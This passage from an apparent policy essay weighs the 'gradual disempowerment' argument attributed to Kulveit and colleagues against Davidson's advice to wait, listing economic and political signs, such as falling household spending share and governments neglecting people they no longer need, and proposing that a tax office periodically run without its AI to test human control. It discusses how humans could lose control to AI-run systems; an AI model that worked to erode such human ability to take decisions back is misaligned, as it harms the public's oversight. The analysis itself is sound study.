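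In the economy, household spending would be more informative than workers' share of income, which both sides of the dispute expect to fall. If people live off capital or public payments, their share of spending could hold up as wages shrink. If households' share of spending fell for many years while AI-run businesses traded mostly with one another, that would support the paper's account. A fall lasting a few years would not be enough, because any investment boom temporarily reduces households' share. Economists would also need to look at how many people own capital, since total household spending could hold up while half the population had almost nothing to spend.

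If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people whose taxes and work governments no longer need will gradually lose public services, legal protections or political influence, particularly in countries that get most of their revenue from AI companies. Their argument would look much weaker if those people kept their vote and continued to win elections with it.

Davidson's advice to wait depends on these signs appearing while people can still act on them. Some might appear late, because relative disempowerment could accompany rising incomes, and few people look for a loss of influence while they are getting richer. Governments could cheaply reduce this problem by testing their ability to take decisions back before they need it. For example, a tax office could run one region without its AI system for a month each year and publish how many cases staff completed, how many they got wrong, and whether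 the vendor or the office's managers tried to cancel the exercise.
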